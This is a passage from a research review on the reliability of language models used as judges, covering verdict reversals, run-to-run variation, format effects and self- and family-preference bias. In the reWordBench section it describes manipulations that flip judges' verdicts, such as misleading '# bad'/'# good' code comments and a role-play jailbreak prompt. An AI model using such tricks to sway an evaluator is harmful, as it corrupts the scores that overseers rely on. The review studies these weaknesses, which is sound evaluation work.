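*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports the same pattern on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The eight main judges were four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases. The reversal rate was 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the MiniMax models. Across the eight judges, more accurate models tended to have lower reversal rates, with a correlation of −0.957.

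Part of that correlation is arithmetic. When one answer is correct, a reversed pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so the reversal rate can't exceed twice the error rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time can reverse at most 20% of pairs, while one that is right half the time can reverse anywhere from none to all of them.

Even large models can reverse often when neither answer is clearly better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversal rates ranged from 24% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate, like Gemma 2's, is above the limit for random wavering, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 is a much larger model. A capable judge can find the correct answers to the questions in QuALITY, but it may have little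 basis for preferring one competent summary to another.

### What a tie hides

Many testers count a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict reverses when the two answers swap positions. This cancels a pure preference for one position, because each answer gets half a point. It also discards any preference the judge had based on the answers' content.

Counting reversed verdicts as ties can make a real preference look smaller, including a judge's preference for its own family. If a judge reverses on 79 of 100 pairs, about as often as Gemma 2, and picks model X in 15 of the other 21, it favours X 71% of the time when its verdict is stable. Counting the reversals as ties gives X 15 + 39.5 = 54.5 points out of 100, which looks like near indifference. In *Who Judges Matters*, the estimated family preference was about three times as large on pairs without reversals, although dropping the reversed pairs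 also gives more weight to the stable judges.

Turning reversals into ties can also lower accuracy. *Judging the Judges* reports that it did so for every judge on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, by 3 to 13 points. This is expected if a tie counts as a miss. A judge that reverses is right in one of the two orders, so it would score half a point on average if asked once in random order, while a tie scores zero. In the study's main test, however, where the pairs were less clear-cut, the same rule raised Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points.

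A judge can avoid reversals by declaring ties. *Who Judges Matters* tried Falcon 40B as a fifth judge and left it out because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its verdicts, against an average of 3.4% for the others. A test that counted only reversals would have rated Falcon as very stable. It is therefore better to report separately the shares of pairs that get the same winner in both answer orders, a different winner in each order, a tie in one order only, and a tie in both. Only pairs in the first group show which answer the judge prefers.

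### Asking the same question again

A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Ayyagari ran four judges on the same Google platform at this setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the test. Sonnet 4.5 was about 40 times less stable than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same developer and generation. Ayyagari suspects that verdicts vary because cloud providers process many requests together and small rounding differences between batches can change a close decision, but did not test this cause in isolation.

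These changes are concentrated in close calls. On comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied at all, it changed about 40% of the time. Flip rates can differ greatly even between questions of the same kind. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on one maths question but had a flip rate of 46% on another. A judge's repeat rate therefore depends on how many close pairs the test contains, so rates from different tests are not comparable.

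How consistently a judge grades the same answer depends on the temperature setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats to temperature, depending on the judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested three leading models at temperature zero on essays from the Thai bar exam, and their consistency still differed somewhat. Agreement between repeated gradings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The test had only 15 cases, and one with widely varying scores contributed to GPT-5.4 Pro's lower figure.

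A judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had GPT-2, a very small model, write 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and two judges scored each one three times with the same instructions.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
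| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama's repeated scores matched one another more closely than Qwen's but were further from the human scores. The difference in distance is well beyond chance, but the difference in correlation could be due to chance, since the 95% intervals overlap (0.145 to 0.405 for Llama and 0.178 to 0.491 for Qwen). Qwen's correlation with the human scores was much higher than Llama's on maths (0.51 against 0.03) but lower on following instructions (0.15 against 0.46). Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the gap, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

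Most of Llama's error was a steady overrating of about 23 points. Averaging more repeats would only estimate that inflated score more precisely.

Voting has the same problem. Yang, Hou and Yang had the smallest Qwen3 model judge each LLMBar pair several times, at a temperature that let its replies vary. It was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with the majority of three and 48.2% with the majority of five. Because the model was right less than half the time, more votes would have lowered its accuracy if its errors had been independent. Its accuracy hardly changed because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. The correlation between its errors was at least 0.94, as it was for the other Qwen3 models.

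### Changing the output format

A judge may rate an answer well but reject it when the prompt asks for a yes or no. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-12B. The model rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The contradiction is mild, because 3 is the middle of the scale and fits either answer, but the descriptions did mean the same thing.

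The researchers wanted to know whether such a judge evaluates the text differently in each format, or evaluates it once and then converts the result badly. They looked inside five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that matched in length but called for opposite verdicts, such as two sentences that mean the same and two that don't.
2. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference in the model's rating.
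3. They repeated this with a yes-or-no question about the same texts.
4. They labelled the parts that mattered in both formats the "latent evaluator", and those that mattered in only one format the "task formatters".

In Gemma-3-12B, 17 attention heads (small units that move information between words) mattered for judging grammar. Three mattered for both ratings and yes-or-no replies, nine for ratings only, and five for yes-or-no replies only. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and those that format the answer were near the end.

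Switching off the shared parts made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, this generally damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equally large random set of parts, so those models seem to have parts that matter more for judging than for recalling facts. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, medical knowledge also suffered badly.

The researchers then copied the activity of the shared parts from a prompt that deserved 5 out of 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that normally produces "No". If those parts encode the verdict, the reply should change to "Yes" (or to "Entailment" in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another). The table shows how often it did.

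| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

*26 pairs or fewer.

The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B, so the shared parts of that model carry a verdict usable in either format. In most other cases it failed. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that accept the copied activity only under narrow conditions, and note that a smaller, targeted change to the same parts could still change the output. But they acknowledge that the "shared" activity may depend on the format in those models. The evidence that a single evaluation underlies every format is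 strong for Qwen2.5-7B and suggestive for the rest.

These percentages measure how well the transfer works, not how often a judge contradicts itself, so they can't be used to rank the families by format stability. They also differ as much within families as between them. For example, the two Qwen models scored 100% and 5.1% on similarity.

Some apparent format effects come from the software that extracts verdicts from the replies. When Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro give its verdict in free text, the software failed to extract about 24% of the verdicts. Testers should count unreadable replies separately, or they will look like changed verdicts.

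### Rewording answers by other models

When neither answer in a pair is the judge's own, any effect of rewording must come from something other than self-preference. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rewording on ten reward models, which score answers during another model's training. Seven of them output only a number. The other three are LLM judges in the usual sense, since they read two answers and name the better one.

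The benchmark applies 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. Some are trivial, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate real noise, such as typing errors or a paraphrase that turns "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" into "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea". A third group targets particular tasks. In the maths questions, for example, the correct solution always had its result in a box and the wrong one always had its result under the heading "Answer", so the researchers swapped the two layouts. The table shows the accuracy of the three LLM judges before and after some of the changes.

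| Change | Skywork-Critic 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B | Self-taught evaluator 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the question and answers | 92% → 92% | 95% → 95% | 92% → 92% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 89% → 86% | 92% → 90% | 91% → 85% |
| Swapped layouts in maths | 95% → 80% | 97% → 83% | 84% → 79% |
| "# bad" after each line of the correct program, "# good" after each line of the faulty one | 97% → 21% | 99% → 42% | 98% → 63% |
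| A role-play prompt that demands an unfiltered reply to a harmful request | 91% → 96% | 92% → 89% | 91% → 8% |

Comments don't affect what a program does, but they reversed most of two judges' verdicts. The role-play prompt is a less clean test of stability because it also changes the request. Paraphrasing had a smaller effect, lowering Skywork-Critic 70B's accuracy from 92% to 82% and that of the number-only models by 8 to 16 points. Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases without a strict check on their meaning, so some of the drop may have come from paraphrases that damaged the answers.

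A fall in accuracy also understates how many verdicts changed. If 12 out of 100 verdicts change from right to wrong and 2 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points although 14 verdicts changed.

For more general judges, there is evidence from Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*. They tested 26 reward models, three of which were ordinary chat models acting as judges. They measured the probability each judge gave to the better answer, before and after an edit, and divided the average fall by the standard deviation of the changes. A fall of 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 12 would give an effect of 0.25. These are the results for everyday chat, where a negative number means the judge became more confident in the better answer:

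| Edit to the answers | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | −0.22 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Markdown layout | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Longer version | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Translation | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Replacing words with synonyms made Llama-3.1-70B less confident in the better answer, even though it had written neither answer. Synonyms shifted the two Qwen models in opposite directions, so there is no sign that Qwen models respond alike. Across all 26 models, verdicts on maths and code were more stable than those on chat and safety.

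A judge that never changes its verdict would pass all of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* therefore also includes edits that should change the verdict, such as rewriting a good answer so that it clearly breaks the scoring rules.

### Why judges differ

Capability is the best-supported explanation for differences in order stability, even after allowing for the arithmetic link between accuracy and reversals. It explains repeat stability much less well, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was far steadier than the larger Sonnet 4.5. How a provider runs each model may matter more for repeat stability.

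Reliance on position accounts for most reversals in the four-family panel, but this does not explain why Gemma 2 relied on position so much more than Qwen 2.5. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) offers a clue by showing that, in four judges, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity before the verdict whether swapping the answers would change it. The classifier also worked on a second benchmark without retraining. The study does not show that this activity causes the reversals.

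Some judges look stable because they use only a small part of the scale. A judge that gives almost every answer a 70 will tend to give the same scores when it is run again, and so will one that rounds to the nearest ten. In Chae and colleagues' study of story constraints, two of the ten judges gave nearly every answer one of two adjacent scores. A tester can check for this by reporting both how much a judge's scores vary between answers and how much they vary when it scores the same answer again.

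Training clearly matters for rewording. Skywork-Critic 70B and the Self-taught evaluator both started from Llama-3.1-70B, yet after the role-play prompt one was right 89% of the time and the other 8%. Wu and colleagues also changed stability directly by training a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores. For an answer with a human score s, the training minimised

(score(y) − s)² + 10 × (score(y) − score(y′))²

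The first term keeps the score close to the human one, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions. On ordinary chat, the average accuracy loss across the benchmark's changes fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The model also became steadier under changes that weren't in its training data, but its accuracy on the original answers dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%.

That leaves little firm evidence for an effect of family itself, because the comparisons between families usually differ in other ways:

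| Comparison | What differs besides family |
|---|---|
| Gemma, Yi, Llama and Qwen in *Who Judges Matters* | Size, which rises in exactly the order in which reversals fall |
| Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Tiwari | Generation, since Llama 3 is the older model |
| Qwen3 and MiniMax in Yang, Hou and Yang | Size and design, with no matched pair |
| Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 in Feldhus and colleagues | Size and generation |
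| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in Zang and colleagues | Little in size or age, but there is only one model of that size per family |

A fairer test would use several sizes from each family, run them all on the same hardware with the same prompts, and compare judges of equal accuracy. If Gemma judges still reversed their verdicts more often than Qwen judges, model family would be a plausible cause of the difference.

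A low reversal rate would not rule out self-preference, because a judge that consistently favours its own text will do so whichever order the answers appear in. Qwen2.5-72B reversed its verdicts least often of the four judges in the panel, yet in Roytburg and colleagues' reruns, its preference for its own wrong answers held up best under different controls.

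## Measuring favour toward the judge's own model family

The usual precaution against self-preference is to use a judge that is not one of the models being compared, but one of those models may still belong to the judge's family. Developers tend to train models in the same family on similar data with similar methods, so a Qwen judge may assign high probability to another Qwen model's wording, or make the same mistake as that model. It could then favour that model for the same reasons that it favours itself.

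The clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges favour a sibling model's answer almost as much as their own. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues do not treat this as separate evidence because the average includes each judge's own answer. But judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and one of those seven was a sibling. Together, the two averages imply a gain of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

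### Across the row or down the column

*Who Judges Matters* built its panel of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges to measure family preference. Each of these four open-weight families supplied one answer to each of 194 prompts. For each prompt, every judge compared all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge had written any of the answers it compared.

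An answer earns 1 point if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and half a point if the verdict changes with the order. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score across all its comparisons. Since the two answers in each comparison share one point, each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

One simple way to look for bias is to compare, within a judge's row, the value for its own family with the average for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004. By this measure, Qwen is the most biased judge and Yi shows almost no bias.

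The error arises because Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. To remove the effect of quality, the tester has to compare different judges' scores for the same candidate, which means reading down the column. Qwen got 0.544 from the other three judges and 0.076 more from its own. Yi got 0.421 from the other three and also 0.076 more from its own, so the two judges favour their families equally.

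| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the others | Row difference | Support from the other judges | Column difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 (0.007 to 0.060) |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.102) |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 (0.056 to 0.111) |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 (0.050 to 0.103) |

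The algebra shows where the row goes wrong. Let *b* be the general strength of a family's answers and γ the extra support that a particular judge gives them:

support = ½ + *b* + γ

Both terms are deviations from an average, so *b* adds up to zero over the four families, and γ adds up to zero along every row and column. For a family and its own judge, this gives

row difference = 4/3 × (*b* + γ)

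column difference = 4/3 × γ

The factor of 4/3 appears because the other three entries must average minus one third of the family's own entry, so subtracting their average from that entry gives 4/3 of it. Answer strength accounts for 0.084 of Qwen's figure of 0.160 and lowers Yi's figure by 0.080. Across the four families, the row differences correlated at 0.95 with answer strength.

The corrected lifts average 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. A repeat with a smaller judge from each family gave an average of 6.6, although Qwen's lift fell to 3.7 and Gemma's rose to 11.5. The repeat may be weaker evidence than it looks, because it used the same answers and the study has only two models per family. If the large judges did not write those answers, the small judges presumably wrote the answers they were judging.

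When judges score answers one at a time, comparing their scores for the same model's texts is not enough to show family favour, because some judges are more generous than others. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a Gemini judge gave Gemini's texts 0.67 for description quality and a GPT judge gave them 0.60. But the Gemini judge also scored GPT's texts 0.10 higher than the GPT judge did, so the 0.07 difference on Gemini's texts is not by itself evidence of family favour. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) adjusts for this by subtracting the judge's general strictness and the evaluated model's average before testing for a family effect.

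### How one judge's bias raises another's lift

The column difference also has a weakness, because the three comparison judges may favour their own families. Suppose that only the Qwen judge is biased, and it gives Qwen 9 extra points in every comparison. Under that judge, Llama loses 9 points in one of its three comparisons, or 3 points on average. The average support for Llama across the three comparison judges then falls by 1 point, so the Llama judge shows a lift of 1 point even though it is fair.

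When every judge is biased, these contributions add up. If each judge takes its extra support evenly from the other three families, the published lifts correspond to biases of about 6.9 points for Gemma, 6.0 for Qwen, 6.0 for Yi and 1.3 for Llama. The Llama figure is well within the margin of error, so the panel is good evidence of family preference in the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges but weak evidence of it in the Llama judge.

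### What the human check adds

Three researchers also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The study dropped one researcher under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four model judges. In a regression on those 248 pairs, adding the human verdict changed the coefficient for "same family" from 0.370 to 0.382. *Who Judges Matters* presents this as independent evidence that quality does not explain the effect.

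Adding the human verdicts to the regression was almost certain to leave the same-family coefficient nearly unchanged. Each answer appears once with its own family's judge and three times with other judges, and its human verdict is the same all four times, so the verdicts can't differ on average between the same-family rows and the rest. They would be more useful for deciding whether the Qwen judge overrates its family or the other three judges underrate it.

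### More predictable text from the same family

The researchers also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so judges assigned about twice the probability, on average, to each token in answers from their own family.

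They then added this advantage to a regression that already accounted for the quality, length and style of the answers. The same-family coefficient fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. An answer's odds of support were 35% higher with a judge from its own family before the adjustment and 12% higher after it. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

This does not prove that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Similar training could make a text more predictable to a judge and, separately, lead the judge to favour the kind of argument the text contains. Predictable text may also be better in ways the controls missed. Coefficients in this type of regression can also change when an added variable has no causal role. The synonym test suggested earlier would test the cause directly if the synonyms were chosen for their predictability.

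### Scores compared with human ratings

Human ratings play a larger part in the work of Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers on six criteria, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained annotators rated every answer on the same criteria. The regression, in words, is:

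judge's score = judge's usual level + β × human score + γ if the answer is its own + λ if a sibling wrote it + adjustment for the criterion + random variation

The family bonus λ does not apply to the judge's own answers, so the regression estimates self-preference and family preference separately. In the paper's simulated example, a judge has a β (the weight on the human score) of 0.8 and a γ (the bonus for its own answers) of 0.25. If an answer has a human score of 0.5, the judge gives it 0.40 when another model wrote it and 0.65 when the judge wrote it.

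GPT and Claude judges gave other models in their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B had a negative self-bias, meaning it scored its own answers too low. The effect appeared mainly in scores for faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the material it was given. Human raters saw almost no difference between the models on faithfulness.

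Even small biases matter here because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00. The measured self-bias was about 0.02, comparable to the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The main results held after adjusting for length, after removing the two weakest models, and after replacing human scores with scores from other language models.

The method relies on human ratings to capture quality. If annotators miss part of the difference between two models, the regression can count that part as self-preference or family preference, a milder form of the row error. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates.

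### Control judges in seven languages

Newer evidence comes from Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers with human preferences in seven languages. They took the rate at which a judge preferred answers from its own family, subtracted the human rate, and then subtracted the same excess for six control judges from other families:

family excess = (judge − humans) − (controls − humans)

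The table shows the results in percentage points. The answers in English came from older models than those in the other languages.

| Judge | Author of the English answers | Excess | Author of the answers in six other languages | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | +11.0 | GPT-4o-mini | +5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | −7.0 | The judge itself | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus | +6.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +7.6 |
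| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B | +5.3 | The judge itself | −3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | +6.2 | Llama-3.3-70B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | +5.2 | Llama-3.3-70B | +5.3 |

Nine of the twelve figures are positive, and eight of those nine concern sibling models. A single figure for a family can mislead. For example, GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured its own answers but favoured GPT-4's answers less than the control judges did.

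The human preferences cancel out of this measure whenever the judge and the controls rule on the same pairs. If a judge prefers its family's answers 60% of the time, while people prefer them 50% of the time and the controls 54%, the excess is 10 − 4 = 6 points, the same as 60 − 54. In practice the pairs differ slightly because some judges gave unreadable verdicts. The measure is in effect another column comparison, and a taste shared by all six controls would distort it.

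Two of the controls, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were among the least reliable judges in the study. A control whose verdicts are partly random picks good answers too rarely, which makes a related judge's preference for them look excessive.

### Why the studies disagree about Llama

*Who Judges Matters* reports a positive lift for Llama, but *Play Favorites* finds no family bias in it. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Llama's lift was the smallest of the four and could come largely from the other judges' biases.

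The two studies also used different tests. One had Llama 3.1 choose between two answers, and the other had Llama 3 score answers one at a time. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that self-preference is much weaker when judges do not compare answers directly, and the same may be true of family preference. One study compared Llama with other judges, and the other compared it with people. If the other judges underrate Llama answers and the Llama judge rates them correctly, the Llama judge will appear to favour its own family when compared with other judges but not when compared with people.

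The material being judged also matters. In *PRIMEAPE*, both 70B Llama judges favoured Llama answers in English but not in the other languages. Since the English answers came from Llama 3 and the rest from Llama 3.3, either the language or the version could explain the difference. Self-preference varied similarly in the rubric study, where the two Llama 4 judges overrated their own code 1.17 and 1.34 times as often as unrelated models' code, but the ratios for medical conversations were 0.80 and 0.71.

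Llama judges therefore seem to favour their own family less than GPT or Claude judges do, and the extent seems to depend more on the task. To settle this, a tester would have the same Llama judges evaluate the same answers in both formats, with human ratings for every answer.

### Judges that mark down their own kind

A judge does not always favour models from its own family. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and a Qwen judge checked whether answers contained certain critical facts. GPT-5.6 Luna found the facts less often than the Qwen judge did for every model, and the gap was largest for GPT-6 Luna, which is from its own family. For that model, GPT-5.6 Luna found the facts in 62% of cases and the Qwen judge in 82%, a gap of 20 points. For the other models, the gap was 12 to 18 points.

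Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, examined favour toward models of the same type, a broader category than family. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token after another. Diffusion models instead fill in a whole block of text and refine it over several steps. Three models of each type answered 150 prompts and scored all six answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. The researchers adapted the regression from *Play Favorites*, replacing "same family" with "same type" and the human score with the average from the other five judges.

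Two judges marked down other models of their own type. The diffusion model DiffusionGemma took off 0.46 points, and the autoregressive Claude Haiku 4.5 took off 0.21. The estimate for all six judges was −0.07 points and not quite significant (p = 0.054), while self-preference was clearly positive overall, at +0.38 points.

Family preference could explain part of DiffusionGemma's result. Google made this model by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model that was also in the panel. Any extra credit DiffusionGemma gave Gemma 4 would raise its scores for autoregressive models and make it look harsher toward diffusion models. Family preference is unlikely to explain the full 0.46-point gap, because Gemma 4 is only one of three autoregressive models and would have needed about 1.4 extra points to produce it. Casu and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require a panel with several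 families of each type.

### Similar mistakes instead of a shared name

A family name may only be a rough stand-in for how alike two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured functional similarity, which depends on the answers that models give and not on who built them. Their measure corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

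similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, one with 70% accuracy and the other with 60%. If their answers were independent, both would be right 42% of the time and they would pick the same wrong option 4% of the time (0.3 × 0.4 / 3), so they would agree on 46% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 73%, their similarity is (0.73 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it also counts partial agreement when their top choices differ.

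Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all the models, a judge's scores correlated with the models' similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

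Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, because a judge without an answer key tends to accept answers that match its own, and the similarity measure counts matching answers to the same questions. Still, models similar to the judge benefit whatever the cause, and removing the judge's own model from a benchmark does not prevent this.

Family only partly accounts for similarity between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised the rate by 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. But accurate models from different companies also made similar mistakes. On a second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong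 answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared components can matter more than a shared developer. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve image-processing models score one another's captions, and adjusted for each judge's strictness and each captioning model's quality. Four models built on Qwen, some of them by other developers, tended to favour one another, doing so in nine of the twelve pairings of judge and captioning model. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors, one of which reuses a component and training data from it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies.

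### Data that would separate family from similarity

The two explanations make different predictions only for siblings that behave differently and for unrelated models that behave alike. In this invented example, the lift is 8 points wherever the cause is present:

| Author of the answer | Lift if family matters | Lift if similarity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling with similar mistakes | +8 | +8 |
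| Sibling with different mistakes | +8 | 0 |
| Unrelated model with similar mistakes | 0 | +8 |
| Unrelated model with different mistakes | 0 | 0 |

A panel with one sibling per judge mostly fills the first and last rows, where the predictions are the same. Pairs that fit the middle rows also exist. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from the same family agreed barely more than unrelated judges did (0.30 against 0.29 on a chance-corrected scale), except for two 70B Llama models, which reached 0.64. A model trained on another company's outputs could serve as the unrelated but similar case.

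A tester would need several models from each of many families, all judging the same answers. One regression would then estimate the own-answer bonus, the family bonus and the effect of similarity. The similarity scores should come from a separate set of questions, so that a single shared mistake doesn't affect both the similarity score and the measured favour. Some of the judged questions should have an answer key, so that the tester can identify the ones the judge solved correctly itself. On those questions, a shared mistake can't explain the verdict, so any remaining favour toward a wrong answer from another model in the judge's family would have to come from the wording or the style of argument.

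## Choosing judges and corrections

Anyone running an evaluation has to decide which judges to use, how they should grade, whether to correct their verdicts and what to publish about them. The right choice depends on what the evaluation is for, because the judge that gives the fairest ranking may not be the one that gets the most individual comparisons right.

### Leaving out related judges

The simplest precaution is not to use the models under test, or models related to them, as judges. This needs no extra model calls, but it may rule out the most accurate judge available. It also doesn't protect against an unrelated judge that makes the same mistakes as one of the candidates.

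*Who Judges Matters* measured the effect of panel make-up by comparison with its balanced panel of four families. When the balanced panel compares a Qwen answer with a Yi answer, the Qwen judge's extra support for the Qwen answer roughly offsets the Yi judge's extra support for the Yi answer. With a panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the balanced panel's (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

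Favouritism does not account for all of that. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, and a Gemma-only panel changed 58.3%, largely because of Gemma's position bias. The study had no answer key, so it can't show that the changed outcomes were worse. But a tester can easily repeat the check by removing each judge in turn to see whether the winner depends on which judges are on the panel.

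A company that can't replace its judge, for example because of cost or a contract, could add a second model to audit it. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models*, where the second model read the judge's reasoning and gave the final verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answered questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people had chosen option B. It was right 80.5% of the time alone, 82.4% with GPT-4o as the auditor, and 88.4% when the researchers chose the auditor to suit the type of cue. Choosing the auditor this way requires knowing in advance which cue is present. None of the cues concerned authorship. A model that resists a cue when it answers alone may still be a poor auditor. On questions with the majority-opinion cue, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time alone, but only 40% when it audited Qwen.

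### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges dilutes any one member's favouritism, but it removes fewer errors than its size suggests, because judges tend to fail on the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference verdict was the majority view of 100 people.

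effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Averaging the verdicts of k independent judges divides the variance of their errors by k, and correlation multiplies that reduced variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five are equivalent to almost 2, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

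All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on this test (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

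Panels can still be useful despite these results, because identifying the best judge requires reference verdicts, and a tester without them may pick a bad one. Kohli also included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected.

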